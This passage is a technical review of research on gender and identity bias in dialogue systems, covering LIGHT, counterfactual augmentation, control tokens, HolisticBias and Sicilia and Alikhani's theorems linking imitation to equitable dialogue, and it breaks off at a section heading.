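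Three annotators checked every persona for offensive content. They flagged just over 2%, and the researchers removed these along with the dialogues based on them. This check missed stereotypes that weren't openly insulting. For example, no annotator flagged the farmer's wife who says she may not be "the most attractive woman ever" and thinks her husband stays with her out of duty.

### A model more skewed than its data

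The researchers trained a chatbot on about 2.2 billion Reddit comments and then on LIGHT. They tested this baseline on dialogues sorted into four groups by the gendered words in the human reply. About 61% of the replies had no gendered words, 27% had only male words, 8% only female words, and 5% both.

When the only gendered words in the human reply were female, 78% of the chatbot's gendered words were male. In one of these dialogues, a character has just introduced herself as Abigail, and the chatbot continues, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

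The 78% isn't an error rate, because a good reply to a woman could mention her father. Results across the whole test set are better evidence that the model amplified the bias in its data. If we weight the four groups by size and assume replies are about equally long, male words make up about 74% of the gendered words in the human replies and 88% in the chatbot's. The chatbot also used gendered words more often, about 2.8 per 100 words compared with 1.7 in the human replies.

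Most of the skew came from LIGHT. Before the Reddit model was trained on the game, 53% of its gendered words in the female-only group were male. The chatbot also searched for a highly probable reply instead of drawing one at random, which probably widened the imbalance, as it would in the example of the doctors. Dinan and colleagues point to these models' related tendency to fall back on generic text.

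### Asking people to write about women

Besides swapping words with CDA, the researchers tried two methods that were new to work on bias in dialogue.

In targeted collection, people write the missing data. Workers first rewrote each gendered persona for the opposite gender, so that a king's description became a queen's. This avoids the ungrammatical sentences that automatic swapping can produce, but if the original character was a stereotype, the new description is still based on it. The researchers therefore also asked workers to create new characters. They gave examples, such as a woman who goes on ambitious adventures, and requested "strong and diverse descriptions" without stereotypes. The workers still created three times as many male characters as female, a more uneven ratio than in the original game.

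Dinan and colleagues dropped the new male characters to restore the balance. They added 2,629 personas in total. Workers used the balanced set to write 507 new dialogues, which amounted to about 6% of the original data, and were told to assume that men and women in this world were equals.

### Telling the model which words to use

The other new method, bias-controlled training, adds a control token to the dialogue context, a marker for the kind of reply the model should write. The four tokens match the four groups in the test: replies with no gendered words, only male words, only female words, or both.

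Suppose a traveller in a training dialogue asks who rules the land, and the human reply is "The queen does, and she is fair." A program finds "queen" and "she" in the reply and no male words, so it adds the "female words only" token to the traveller's question. The model then learns to produce the reply from the question and the token. After many such examples, the model associates each token with a type of reply.

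When the chatbot is in use, there is no human reply to inspect, so the developer has to choose the token. With the "no gendered words" token, the chatbot might answer that the crown rules the land, and with "male words only" it would probably name a king.

The table gives the results for each method and for all three together. Word overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's words that also occur in the human reply with the share of the human's words that the model used. The last column is weighted by group size, as above.

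| Model | Word overlap with human reply | Gendered words per 100 where the human used none | Male share where the human used only female words | Male share in the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies | – | 0 | 0% | 74% |
| Baseline | 11.42 | 2.37 | 78% | 88% |
| CDA | 11.62 | 0.88 | 56% | 68% |
| Targeted collection | 10.44 | 2.76 | 72% | 83% |
| Control token | 11.38 | 0.14 | 3% | 77% |
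| All three | 11.99 | 0.14 | 7% | 75% |

Dinan and colleagues write that each method improved on the baseline in gendered words, male share and overlap. Their figures support this only for CDA and for the combination. Targeted collection alone lowered the overlap and slightly increased the use of gendered words, and the control token alone barely changed the overlap.

The two models with control tokens also received information about the right answer that no deployed chatbot would have. For each test dialogue, the researchers set the token according to whether the human reply contained male or female words. This explains the very low figures in the female-only group. It also explains why the combined model's gendered words were still 75% male overall, since the tokens carried over the imbalance of the human replies. CDA came closer to equal numbers of male and female words than the combination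 did.

The researchers also tested the combined model with the same token throughout. With "no gendered words", overlap was 11.61, which was above the baseline but kept only about a third of the combined model's gain. CDA alone did as well without any token. Overlap fell to about 10.6 with either single-gender token and to 9.79 with "both".

The token also largely overrode the context in these runs. When the researchers set "male words only" for dialogues in which the human had used only female words, 96% of the model's gendered words were male. The model had learned to follow the token rather than work out who is in the conversation. A separate program could predict the right token from the context, but if trained on LIGHT, it could learn the same skew.

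### Offence and engagingness

A classifier judged 10.37% of the combined model's replies offensive, compared with 14.25% of the baseline's and 13.0% of the human replies, so the combined model was less offensive than the people it learned from. The researchers did not report offence rates for the separate methods, so it is unclear which of them helped. The lower rate is an improvement in quality, but they did not compare replies about women with replies about men, so we can't tell whether treatment became more equal.

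The researchers collected 100 conversations between workers and the chatbots. Human evaluators saw a conversation with the baseline next to one with the combined model, and chose which was more engaging and which made the speaker's gender harder to predict. The gender question worked better than asking about sexism directly. Evaluators found the speaker's gender significantly harder to predict in the combined model's conversations, and they found the two models about equally engaging.

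In this comparison the combined model always received the "no gendered words" token, so evaluators rated a chatbot that hardly mentioned men or women. "Queen" is among the combined model's 20 most frequent words when the tokens follow the human replies, but the list contains no gendered noun when the model gets the neutral token. The comparison suggests that a chatbot can drop gendered words without boring people. It did not test whether people would enjoy a game with as many queens as kings.

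### What a count of gendered words can detect

Liu and colleagues objected that the study has no accurate definition of gender bias. They argued that counting gendered words confuses bias with reasonable differences between men and women, and that human evaluation is subjective and hard to scale. In the paper on Debiased-Chat, they also objected that Dinan's team encouraged replies that reveal no gender, and argued that a fair chatbot should be able to call a woman an actress.

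The objection to counting gendered words is sound, because a balanced count can still include stereotypes. "My mother cooks for my father" has one female word and one male word, so a chatbot could reach parity by producing only sentences like it. Conversely, a servant who addresses a king as "sire" adds to the male count without treating anyone unfairly. The word lists also lacked "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT, so the count missed some of the game's most contemptuous words for women.

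The criticism about hidden gender is less fair. It applies to the neutral setting, but the other three tokens produce gendered replies, and where the human had used only male words, 98% of the combined model's gendered words were male. Liu and colleagues also count words from fixed lists, of careers and family members, and these words, like "king", can be apt or biased. Their test compares replies to messages that already mention someone, so it cannot detect that a chatbot never mentions a woman when the message leaves the choice open. Counting gendered words can detect this, though it misses something that their test detects.

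A count alone can be misleading, as newer models show. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write the opening of a story about a person in a given occupation, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. They inferred the main character's gender from the name. The models typically made 65% to more than 80% of the characters female, whereas GPT-2 XL, from the same year as the LIGHT study, made 82% male.

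The models had more women in nearly every job, but when Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs from most male to most female, the order in all ten models was closer to people's stereotypes than to actual US employment. The researchers think fine-tuning and preference training caused the shift towards women. The comparison with GPT-2 XL fits this explanation, but that model also differs from the newer ones in size and training text.

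The direction of the gender imbalance depends on the task. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) found that 61% of the gender cues in models' short stories were male. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), models that invented workers for 41 occupations slightly overrepresented women on average but made truck drivers, builders and electricians even more male than they are in reality. Checking what characters do would catch more of these biases. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, proposes that changing "daughter" to "son" in a request should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in the story, unless the request mentions relevant interests.

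### The neutral setting in later chatbots

Facebook's researchers kept using the control tokens, mainly to avoid gendered words. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) applied the same four tokens to a larger chatbot and fixed the setting at "no gendered words". According to the paper, the method covers only explicitly male or female words on a fixed list.

*Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue* (2020) describes a chatbot that discusses pictures, where the neutral setting had a clearer purpose. The chatbot could call a woman in a photograph "he", and avoiding gendered words prevents that mistake. The setting made replies with male words about nine times rarer and replies with female words about four times rarer. Avoiding gender is sensible when the system would have to guess it from a person's looks, but unhelpful when the person has already said she is the queen.

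### Three remedies for names

Word lists also miss bias that doesn't involve gendered words, such as a tendency to discuss shopping with women and finance with men. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) therefore distinguishes the gender of the person spoken about, the person addressed and the speaker. Smith and Williams used a classifier from that work in their 2021 study of names, in which one copy of BlenderBot introduced itself to another. They compared three remedies, including the random replacement of names described earlier.

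The second remedy was a control token, which they tried in two forms. In one, the gender classifier labelled each line of a conversation as male, female or neutral, and the chatbot later ran with "neutral". In the other, a line got a "bias" token if its words were, on average, more typical of conversations with names of the same gender, and the chatbot later ran with "no bias". The third remedy, unlikelihood training, penalizes the model for producing words that are overused with names of one gender, and the penalty grows with the overuse.

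The first two columns below show how many percentage points above chance the classifier scored when guessing gender from the conversation. The third measures how much word choice differs between conversations with women's names and those with men's names.

| BlenderBot version | After a name | After a line such as "I am a petite woman" | Difference in word choice | Offensive lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
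| Original | 1.40 | 2.92 | 0.098 | 0.23% |
| Extra training without a remedy | 1.10 | 2.47 | 0.103 | 0.19% |
| Random names | 0.15 | 2.32 | 0.035 | 0.18% |
| Token from gender classifier | 0.89 | 2.85 | 0.215 | 0.29% |
| Token from word statistics | 0.12 | 1.75 | 0.150 | 0.21% |
| Unlikelihood training on whole replies | 0.34 | 1.26 | 0.074 | 0.35% |

Both tokens lowered the classifier's advantage but increased the difference in word choice, and the classifier-based token more than doubled it. A chatbot can therefore score as fairer on a classifier test while treating names more differently by another measure. Smith and Williams suggest that the token is an indirect method, because the model has to learn which features of the training lines the token stands for. Random names and unlikelihood training weaken the link between name and words directly.

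Unlikelihood training generalized best to explicit statements of gender. However, evaluators found the named speaker more human than the original in only 44% of comparisons, a significant drop, and offensive lines became more frequent, though still rare. With the token from word statistics, evaluators preferred the named speaker for a long conversation 56% of the time, which was also significant.

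Smith and Williams also ask whether users want a chatbot that ignores names. Some people might feel that it erases their identity, and ideally users could decide for themselves whether a system makes assumptions about them. The researchers chose to avoid such assumptions until developers have finer control over chatbots.

### Equal style for 600 descriptions

In 2022, Smith and colleagues at Meta (formerly Facebook) extended the token to many groups at once. They combined identity descriptions with 26 sentence patterns to produce HolisticBias, a dataset of about 460,000 sentences. More than two dozen people contributed, including members of several of the communities described. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) calls the dataset "a foundational resource".

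To decide which replies were biased, the researchers used a classifier that gives each reply a probability for each of 217 styles, such as sympathetic or confused. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities for one reply, $m_d$ the average list for all replies to description $d$, and $\bar m$ the average across all descriptions. The bias of the reply is

$$b=(p-\bar m)\cdot(m_d-\bar m)$$

This is high when a reply departs from the overall average in the same direction as the chatbot's typical reply to that description. In the researchers' example, the description is "poly", short for polyamorous. Replies to it are on average 1.8% sympathetic and 2.4% confused, compared with 2.4% and 0.9% across all descriptions. One reply, in which the chatbot admits that it doesn't know what the word means, scores 0.4% and 5.3%. Using only these two styles, in percentage points, its bias is

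$$(-2.0)(-0.6)+(4.4)(1.5)=7.8$$

A warmer reply, with 4.2% and 0.1%, has a bias of −2.3. The training program adds a "bias" token to the context of replies whose bias is above a threshold and a "no bias" token to the context of the rest. The chatbot then runs with the "no bias" token.

The training reduced the misplaced sympathy. For the 20 disability descriptions with the most biased replies, the share of BlenderBot's replies containing "I'm sorry to hear" fell from 30% to 19%. But the share of replies that repeated the user's sentence rose from 17.3% to 20.0%. Copying can look fair by this measure because a copied sentence has much the same style whatever the description, but copying a hateful sentence is harmful. When the user wrote that they hated some group of deaf people, the original chatbot repeated the sentence 25% of the time and the retrained one 100% of the time.

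Overall, the share of BlenderBot's replies that a classifier labeled offensive rose from 13.0% to 14.2%, while DialoGPT's fell from 6.3% to 5.3%. These figures are uncertain because the classifier reacts to some of the descriptions themselves, so a chatbot that repeats them more often can seem more offensive.

Human evaluators preferred the retrained BlenderBot in 50% of comparisons and the retrained DialoGPT in 45%, and neither result differs significantly from an even split. But the researchers had removed potentially inflammatory prompts and any replies the classifier flagged as unsafe before the evaluators saw the conversations. The ratings therefore exclude the conversations in which the retrained chatbot was most likely to repeat a user's hatred.

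## A theory of learning equitable dialogue from biased human conversations

Researchers working with Twitter data, LIGHT and BlenderBot tried to make chatbots fairer by changing the data or the training objective. Such changes may be unnecessary if people in a corpus speak about women correctly but too rarely, because a system that imitates those people closely enough might also learn to be fair. Sicilia and Alikhani worked out mathematically when that is possible and presented the result at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2023. Their two theorems connect a definition of equity with a measure of how closely a system imitates the dialogue it should produce.

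### Score parity and the parity gap

A dialogue $D$ takes place in a context $C$. If two people discuss a photograph, for example, $C$ includes the photograph and $D$ is everything they say. A distribution $\mathbb{G}$ gives the probability of each pair $(C,D)$, so one can think of it as an endless corpus.

The protected attribute $A$ is 1 if the context exhibits some characteristic, such as female gender, and 0 otherwise. In Sicilia and Alikhani's example of a tutoring dialogue, $A$ is 1 if the topic is a female scientist and 0 if it is science in general. The value 0 therefore covers contexts about men and contexts about nobody in particular. Some contexts, such as a blurred photograph, can leave the attribute uncertain, so the theory treats $A$ as random, with probabilities that depend on $C$.

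A scoring function $s(D,A)$ turns a dialogue into a number from 0 to 1. The distribution satisfies score parity if the average score is the same for both values of the attribute:

$$\mathbb{E}[s(D,0)\mid A=0]=\mathbb{E}[s(D,1)\mid A=1]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the condition after the bar restricts the average to one group. The parity gap measures how far a distribution is from parity:

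$$\Delta(\mathbb{G})=\big|\,\mathbb{E}[s(D,0)\mid A=0]-\mathbb{E}[s(D,1)\mid A=1]\,\big|$$

Suppose $s$ is the output of a toxicity classifier, and dialogues about Muslims score 0.12 on average while all other dialogues score 0.05. The parity gap is then 0.07. Toxicity scores, like sentiment scores, are computed from the text alone, without $A$. For such scores, score parity amounts to what classification researchers call demographic parity, an equal rate of some outcome for each group.

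Liu and colleagues' criterion for the Twitter chatbots also compares two averages, but over contexts that are identical except for the swapped words. Score parity allows any contexts, so researchers can use it when the attribute is hard to swap, as in a photograph, but a gap in scores may then come from a difference in topic. If a corpus mentions Muslims mostly in connection with wars, the dialogues about them may score as more toxic even if nobody in the corpus is hostile to Muslims.

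For an attribute with several values, such as religion, one measures a separate gap for each value, comparing Muslims with everyone else, then Jews with everyone else, and so on. For a score such as toxicity, these gaps are all zero only if every group has the same average score.

### Scoring errors instead of words

Demographic parity is the wrong goal for words that depend on the attribute. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proved that it can force classifiers to make errors, and the argument carries over to pronouns. Suppose a female word is right in a share $b_1$ of the contexts about women and a share $b_0$ of the other contexts. Demographic parity requires the system to use female words at the same rate $p$ in both. Its error rate must then be at least $|b_1-p|$ in the contexts about women and at least $|b_0-p|$ in the others, so the two error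 rates sum to at least $|b_1-b_0|$.

For pronouns about a known person, $b_1$ is 1 and $b_0$ is 0, so under demographic parity the error rates for men and women add up to at least 100%. A system satisfies demographic parity if it always writes "he", writes "he" 80% of the time for everyone, or chooses by coin toss, and in each case the two error rates add up to exactly 100%.

The alternative is accuracy parity, which Zhao and Gordon define as equal error rates. To express it as score parity, Sicilia and Alikhani let $v(D)$ be 1 if the dialogue contains a word for the protected group, such as "she" or "woman", and 0 if it does not. They then choose the score

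$$s(D,A)=|A-v(D)|$$

The score is 1 if the dialogue omits such words when the attribute is present or uses one when it is absent, and 0 otherwise. The average score in each group is therefore an error rate, and the parity gap is the difference between the two error rates. A system that makes no errors has a gap of zero, even though it would violate demographic parity here.

This score is only as good as $v$, which checks for a female word anywhere in the dialogue. If a system calls a female doctor "he" but mentions "her mother", the dialogue counts as correct.

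### Test divergence from an equitable goal

Sicilia and Alikhani (2022), in *LEATHER*, had already introduced a measure of how closely a system's dialogue resembles human dialogue. They wanted to fix a problem with existing training methods, which could make a system better at its task but its language more repetitive. Since "human-like" can mean many things, they let the developer decide what to measure by choosing one or more tests. Each test $h$ gives a dialogue a score from 0 to 1.

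The measure is test divergence. To estimate it, one takes a context and a dialogue from a goal corpus, then lets the system hold its own dialogue in the same context. One runs the test on both dialogues, notes the difference without its sign, and averages over many contexts:

$$\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h(D,A,U)-h(\hat D,A,U)|\,\big]$$

$D$ is the goal dialogue and $\hat D$ is the system's dialogue. $\theta$ is the set of numbers in the model that training adjusts. $U$ covers anything else that affects the test result, such as which rater happens to judge the dialogue. The equity theorems do not use $U$. Sicilia and Alikhani added $A$ in 2023.

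Suppose the test is the share of questions about colour. If the person asked two such questions out of eight and the system asked four out of eight, the difference is 0.25. It would also be 0.25 if the system had asked none, because the aim is to match the person's share, not to score high. Familiar measures such as BLEU, which measures the overlap between a dialogue and a human reference, fit the same formula. The human dialogue overlaps perfectly with itself and scores 1, so test divergence is 1 minus the system's average BLEU score.

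The system's dialogue also depends on the software that picks each word from the model's probabilities. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) found that fairness varied significantly with this software's settings. A test divergence therefore describes a model with particular settings, and a developer who changes those settings has to measure the divergence again.

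The goal in the 2022 framework was usually human dialogue, which may be unfair. The 2023 theory therefore replaces it with an equitable goal, a distribution that satisfies score parity and is balanced, meaning that $A=1$ and $A=0$ each have probability one half. Balance makes mistakes about a rare group count as much as mistakes about a common one.

An equitable goal is not necessarily a good one, so developers have to choose a goal that is both. For example, a balanced corpus in which half of all replies are rude, regardless of whom they are about, meets the definition of an equitable goal for rudeness. A system that is always polite would have a test divergence of 0.5 from this goal.

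### Why closeness to the goal limits the gap

The first theorem uses the score $s$ as the test. It states that the parity gap of the system's dialogue is at most twice its test divergence from an equitable goal:

$$\Delta(\hat{\mathbb{G}}_\theta)\le 2\,\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)$$

The distribution $\hat{\mathbb{G}}_\theta$ takes its contexts from the goal and its dialogues from the system. For the proof, let $x$ be the goal's average score, which is the same for both groups because the goal satisfies score parity, and let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the system's average scores for the two groups.

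1. The goal is balanced, so test divergence is half the average difference in one group plus half the average difference in the other.
2. An average of unsigned differences is never smaller than the unsigned difference between the averages, because differences in opposite directions can cancel out only in the second. Therefore $\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)\ge\tfrac12\big(|x-e_0|+|x-e_1|\big)$.
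3. The distance from $e_0$ to $e_1$ is no more than the distance from $e_0$ to $x$ plus the distance from $x$ to $e_1$. So the parity gap $|e_0-e_1|$ is at most $|x-e_0|+|x-e_1|$, which by step 2 is at most twice the test divergence.

The published proof replaces step 3 with four cases, depending on whether $x$ lies above, below or between the other two numbers. One case contains a typo, but the result is correct.

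Suppose the goal dialogues contain no errors and the system errs in 20% of contexts about women and in no others. Its test divergence from the balanced goal is half of 0.20, or 0.10. The theorem bounds the gap at 0.20, which is exactly the system's gap.

In other cases the limit is far above the real gap. A system that errs 20% of the time for everyone has a test divergence of 0.20 and a parity gap of zero. It satisfies accuracy parity because it is equally wrong about both groups, and only the test divergence shows its mistakes. The three pronoun policies (always writing "he", writing it four times in five, and tossing a coin) all have a test divergence of 0.5 from a balanced goal with correct pronouns, but their parity gaps are 1, 0.6 and 0.

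Even a perfect imitator can have a large test divergence. Suppose the goal dialogue and the system's dialogue are each independently rude 10% of the time in every context. In 18% of contexts, one will be rude and the other polite, so the test divergence is 0.18. The theorem then only limits the gap to 0.36, although the real gap is zero. The guarantee is much more useful for properties that the context determines, such as the right pronoun, than for properties that vary from one reply to the next.

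Sicilia and Alikhani conclude that developers can reuse any method that reduces test divergence from human dialogue. They only need to replace the human corpus with an equitable one, for instance by adding swapped copies or removing dialogues about the larger group. The theorem doesn't cover how to construct such a corpus.

### When the unaltered human data are enough

The second theorem covers training on unmodified human conversations, which have distribution $\mathbb{H}$. It assumes that there is an equitable goal $\mathbb{G}$ related to $\mathbb{H}$ in two ways.

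Context-awareness means that people in the data respond to any given context as they would in the goal, so $\Pr(D\mid C)$ is the same in both. For example, if the context shows that a doctor is a woman, people in the data call her "she" as often as they would in the goal.

Context-preservation means that the distribution of contexts within each group, $\Pr(C\mid A)$, is also the same in the goal and the human data. If a third of the women in the goal are surgeons, then a third of the women in the human data must be surgeons, however few women the data contain. Sicilia and Alikhani give an example that would violate this condition, in which the goal protects Asian men and the data contain Asian women.

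The theorem also assumes that the human dialogue, the system's dialogue and the attribute are independent once the context is known. Under this assumption, someone who has seen the photograph would learn nothing more about the person's gender from either dialogue, and nothing more about the human's questions from the system's questions.

Let $\beta$ be the share of the rarer value of the attribute in the human data. If 10% of the contexts are about women, $\beta$ is 0.1. The core of the theorem is

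$$\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{H}}(\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{H}}$ is the test divergence from the human data. The factor $1/(2\beta)$ comes from reweighting. By context-awareness and independence, the average difference between the system's score and the other score within any one context is the same for the goal as for the human data. The two test divergences are therefore averages of the same numbers, but with different weights. By context-preservation, the weights differ only because the goal gives each group half the total. Moving from the human data to the goal raises the rarer group from a share of $\beta$ to one half, which multiplies its weights by $1/(2\beta)$. The commoner group's weights shrink. No context's weight grows by more than $1/(2\beta)$, so neither does the average.

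Combining the two theorems gives a limit on the parity gap in terms of imitation alone:

$$\Delta(\hat{\mathbb{G}}_\theta)\le 2\,\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)\le\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{H}}(\theta)$$

Suppose women appear in 10% of the contexts, the human dialogues are all correct, and the system errs in 20% of the contexts about women and in no others. Its test divergence from the human data is 10% of 0.20, or 0.02, which looks like excellent imitation. On the balanced goal, the test divergence is five times as large, 0.10, and the parity gap is 0.20. The combined limit is 0.02 divided by 0.1, or 0.20, which equals the parity gap, so the guarantee can't be any stronger without further assumptions. Zhao and Gordon similarly note that a classifier's overall error can be small even if its error on the minority group is large.

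The next table shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as a group gets rarer.

| Share of the rarer group, $\beta$ | Factor $1/(2\beta)$ | Largest gap possible if divergence from the human data is 0.02 | Divergence from the human data that guarantees a gap of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 50 | No limit | 0.0005 |

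The 1,000 dialogues about doctors, 800 about men and 200 about women, show how the limit compares with real gaps. The humans always used the correct pronouns, so a model's test divergence from the corpus is its overall error rate.

| Policy for choosing the pronoun | Divergence from the human data | Largest gap the theorems allow | Actual parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
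| "He" four times in five, at random | 0.32 | No limit | 0.60 |
| Follows the cues in the context | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model that follows the cues imitates people best and is the most equitable, as expected from the theory. But the random policy has a smaller gap than a policy of always writing "he", even though it imitates people less well. Better imitation lowers the largest possible gap but does not necessarily lower the actual gap.

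A developer who knows which contexts belong to which group can measure the gap without the theorems, which are mainly useful for choosing a training method beforehand. Sicilia and Alikhani expect that, if the conditions hold, a method that makes dialogue more human-like will also make it more equitable. They tested this prediction on a guessing game about pictures.

### The amount of data and the cost of rebalancing

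The test divergences above are averages over endless data, while a real corpus has some number $m$ of independent dialogues. The full theorem allows for this. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every possible setting $\theta$ of the model satisfies

$$2\beta\,\mathrm{TD}_{\mathbb{G}}(\theta)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|h(\tilde D_i,\tilde A_i)-h(\hat D_i,\tilde A_i)\big|+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

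The sum is the test divergence on the corpus. $\tilde D_i$ is the $i$th human dialogue, $\tilde A_i$ is its attribute, and $\hat D_i$ is what the system produces in the same context. The square root is the data-efficiency term, which is needed because the corpus may be unrepresentative and because $\theta$ was fitted to it. $\Theta$ is the set of possible model settings, and $\log|\Theta|$ is the number of bits needed to specify one of them.

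For a neural network, the allowance is too large to give a useful numerical bound. Even a tiny network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has a $\log|\Theta|$ of 32 million. With 100,000 dialogues, the square root is about 12.6. Test divergence cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the formula does not narrow its possible values.

Measuring on held-out dialogues makes the limit on the parity gap much tighter, because only one setting is being evaluated and $\log|\Theta|$ is therefore zero. With 10,000 such dialogues and $\delta$ at 5%, the square root is about 0.014. If the rarer group has a 10% share, this adds as much as 0.14 to the limit, which is still large.

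Sicilia and Alikhani use the data-efficiency term to argue that rebalancing can backfire. If a developer discards dialogues until a fraction $\alpha$ remains, the term becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Theta|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2\alpha m}}$$

With one attribute to balance, keeping every dialogue about the rarer group and an equal number of others leaves $\alpha=2\beta$, which is 40% in the doctor corpus. Adding swapped copies avoids discarding any dialogues, but 1,000 dialogues and their 1,000 copies are not 2,000 independent conversations. Learning theory that assumes independent examples therefore can't count each copy as a full additional example.

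Rebalancing isn't necessarily worse overall. If $\beta$ is 0.1, discarding dialogues multiplies the data-efficiency term by $1/\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 2.2. Training on all the data avoids that, but the second theorem then multiplies the whole limit by $1/0.2$, or 5. In this simple case, rebalancing does better under the formula. Sicilia and Alikhani acknowledge in their appendix that the factor for unaltered data is larger, but they call it only slightly larger.

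Sicilia and Alikhani argue that further problems can make rebalancing the worse option. The developer must estimate $\beta$ from the same data before deciding how much to discard, which adds error. Balancing several attributes at once can also mean discarding much more data. With $\beta$ at 0.1, these problems would have to more than double the data-efficiency term before rebalancing came out worse, even if the system imitated the corpus perfectly. They leave the formal comparison to future work and describe the overall disadvantage of rebalancing as a conjecture. Both formulas give only upper limits on the error, so the method with the higher limit doesn't necessarily have the higher error.

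### When the conditions fail

Context-awareness and context-preservation are strict conditions because together they imply that the human data already satisfies score parity. If people respond to each context as in the goal, and each group's contexts are the same as in the goal, then each group's average score must also be the same. The goal satisfies score parity, so the human data must too. The only fault the data can have under the second theorem is that one group appears more often than another.

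The word "biased" in the title of Sicilia and Alikhani's paper therefore has a narrower meaning than a reader might expect. They define bias as the absence of equity and require equitable goals to be balanced, so 800 fair dialogues about men and 200 fair ones about women count as biased data. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, object to treating bias as the opposite of fairness and recommend distinguishing bias from discrimination. The distinction is useful here because the second theorem applies to unbalanced data but not to data in which people discriminate.

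Developers can use this consequence as a check. If the human data have a parity gap too large to be due to chance, at least one condition fails for that score. In the doctor corpus with rude replies, the rates of 10% for men and 20% for women give a gap of 0.10. The second theorem therefore does not apply, even though the corpus is perfectly balanced.

The first theorem still applies to such a corpus if someone adds demographically swapped copies of its conversations, which make it an equitable target. The system can then learn equal treatment by imitating the corpus, but it can't do so without this extra work on the data.

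Sicilia and Alikhani defend context-awareness mainly on grounds of accuracy. If people infer the attribute correctly from the context, their dialogue should satisfy "accuracy parity, at least". They also warn that anyone applying the theory to new data should check both conditions first. People's choice of pronoun for someone they can see is a good candidate for the theory. Hostility on social media is a poor one, because a person can know that a politician is a woman and insult her for it. *Online Anti-sexist Speech* (2025) cites earlier findings that online abuse disproportionately targets women in the UK Parliament.

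The check can give different results for different scores on the same corpus. *Invisible Women in Digital Diplomacy* did not find that women ambassadors received more negative replies than men. In the simplest comparison, the share of negative replies was 0.37 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the share of positive replies was 6.1 points higher. A chatbot that imitated these replies would come close to parity of negativity but fail parity of positivity, because it would respond positively to women more often.

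The result can also depend on whose replies the corpus contains. *Shooting the Messenger?* (2025) found no significant overall difference in the harassment that women and men in journalism received on X, but harassment from right-wing positions especially targeted women. A corpus that passes the check as a whole can therefore contain communities that would fail it, and a chatbot trained mostly on one of them could pick up its habits.

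Context-preservation can fail even if everyone is polite. In the fantasy game LIGHT, the daughter mostly did household chores. For women to go on adventures as often as men, the contexts in which they appear have to change. Imitating the old dialogues more closely won't prepare a chatbot for these new contexts, which is a reason to pay people to write about new characters, as Dinan and colleagues did.

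Ambiguous contexts cause a less obvious problem. If a kind of blurred photograph is equally common among pictures of men and pictures of women, half of these photographs show women in a balanced collection, but only 20% do in a corpus where 20% of the pictures are of women. Context-preservation allows this difference, but the second theorem also assumes that a given context has the same probability of exhibiting the attribute in both distributions. With unbalanced data, both assumptions can hold only if every context completely determines the attribute. The theory's guarantee for unbalanced data therefore excludes corpora with photographs that leave the person's gender uncertain, even though its definitions allow them.

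### Later use of the theory

The theorems seem to have had little influence so far. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites the work only as one of several ways to measure bias from the text a model writes. The paper mentions that an external classifier can introduce its own biases, a criticism of such measures that also applies to score parity. If a toxicity classifier reacts to the word "Muslim" itself, a system can satisfy score parity while being gentler with Muslims than with others, or fail it while treating everyone alike.

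The ACL Anthology lists ten papers by Anthony Sicilia from 2024 and 2025. Half of them concern uncertainty, such as how well language models predict the outcome of a negotiation. Judging by their abstracts, none of the ten extends the equity theorems.

In a later paper, *An Active Learning Framework for Inclusive Generation by Large Language Models*, Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) deal with rare groups differently. They start from the same problem of skewed proportions but choose more carefully which examples to add, instead of discarding common ones. Their main task was to write polite replies that counter hateful statements about groups such as women, Muslims and migrants. The pool of statements contained few about people of colour or disabled people, so a random sample would too.

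The researchers sorted the pool into ten clusters of similar statements. In each round, they picked the statements from each cluster to which the model gave the least safe replies, according to a second model's ratings. GPT-4 wrote a better reply to each statement, two annotators checked these replies, and the researchers trained the model on them. The procedure doesn't require knowing which groups are rare, because every cluster contributes the same number of examples, however unusual it is.

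They compared this with training on randomly chosen statements and with picking the least safe cases without clustering. Each version used 200 training examples, and the annotators judged 400 replies from each. Effectiveness is the share of replies that countered the statement. Spread is the standard deviation of the error rates across the targeted groups, calculated from the published variances.

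| Choice of training examples | FLAN-T5: effectiveness | FLAN-T5: spread between groups | Mistral 7B: effectiveness | Mistral 7B: spread between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 65.0% | 10.0 points | 85.8% | 11.4 points |
| Least safe cases | 70.5% | 7.8 points | 86.5% | 8.5 points |
| Least safe cases from each cluster | 75.8% | 7.0 points | 89.3% | 4.2 points |

The examples were chosen using only FLAN-T5, a small model, but they also helped Mistral 7B, a larger one. Both models became more accurate and performed more evenly across groups, so there was no trade-off between equity and quality in this case. However, the test statements were randomly sampled from the same pool, so the error rates for the rarest groups are based on few statements. Hassan and colleagues also note that their method can't completely solve the problem of representation, since it can only choose examples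 that are already in the pool.

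## A guessing game that tests the theory

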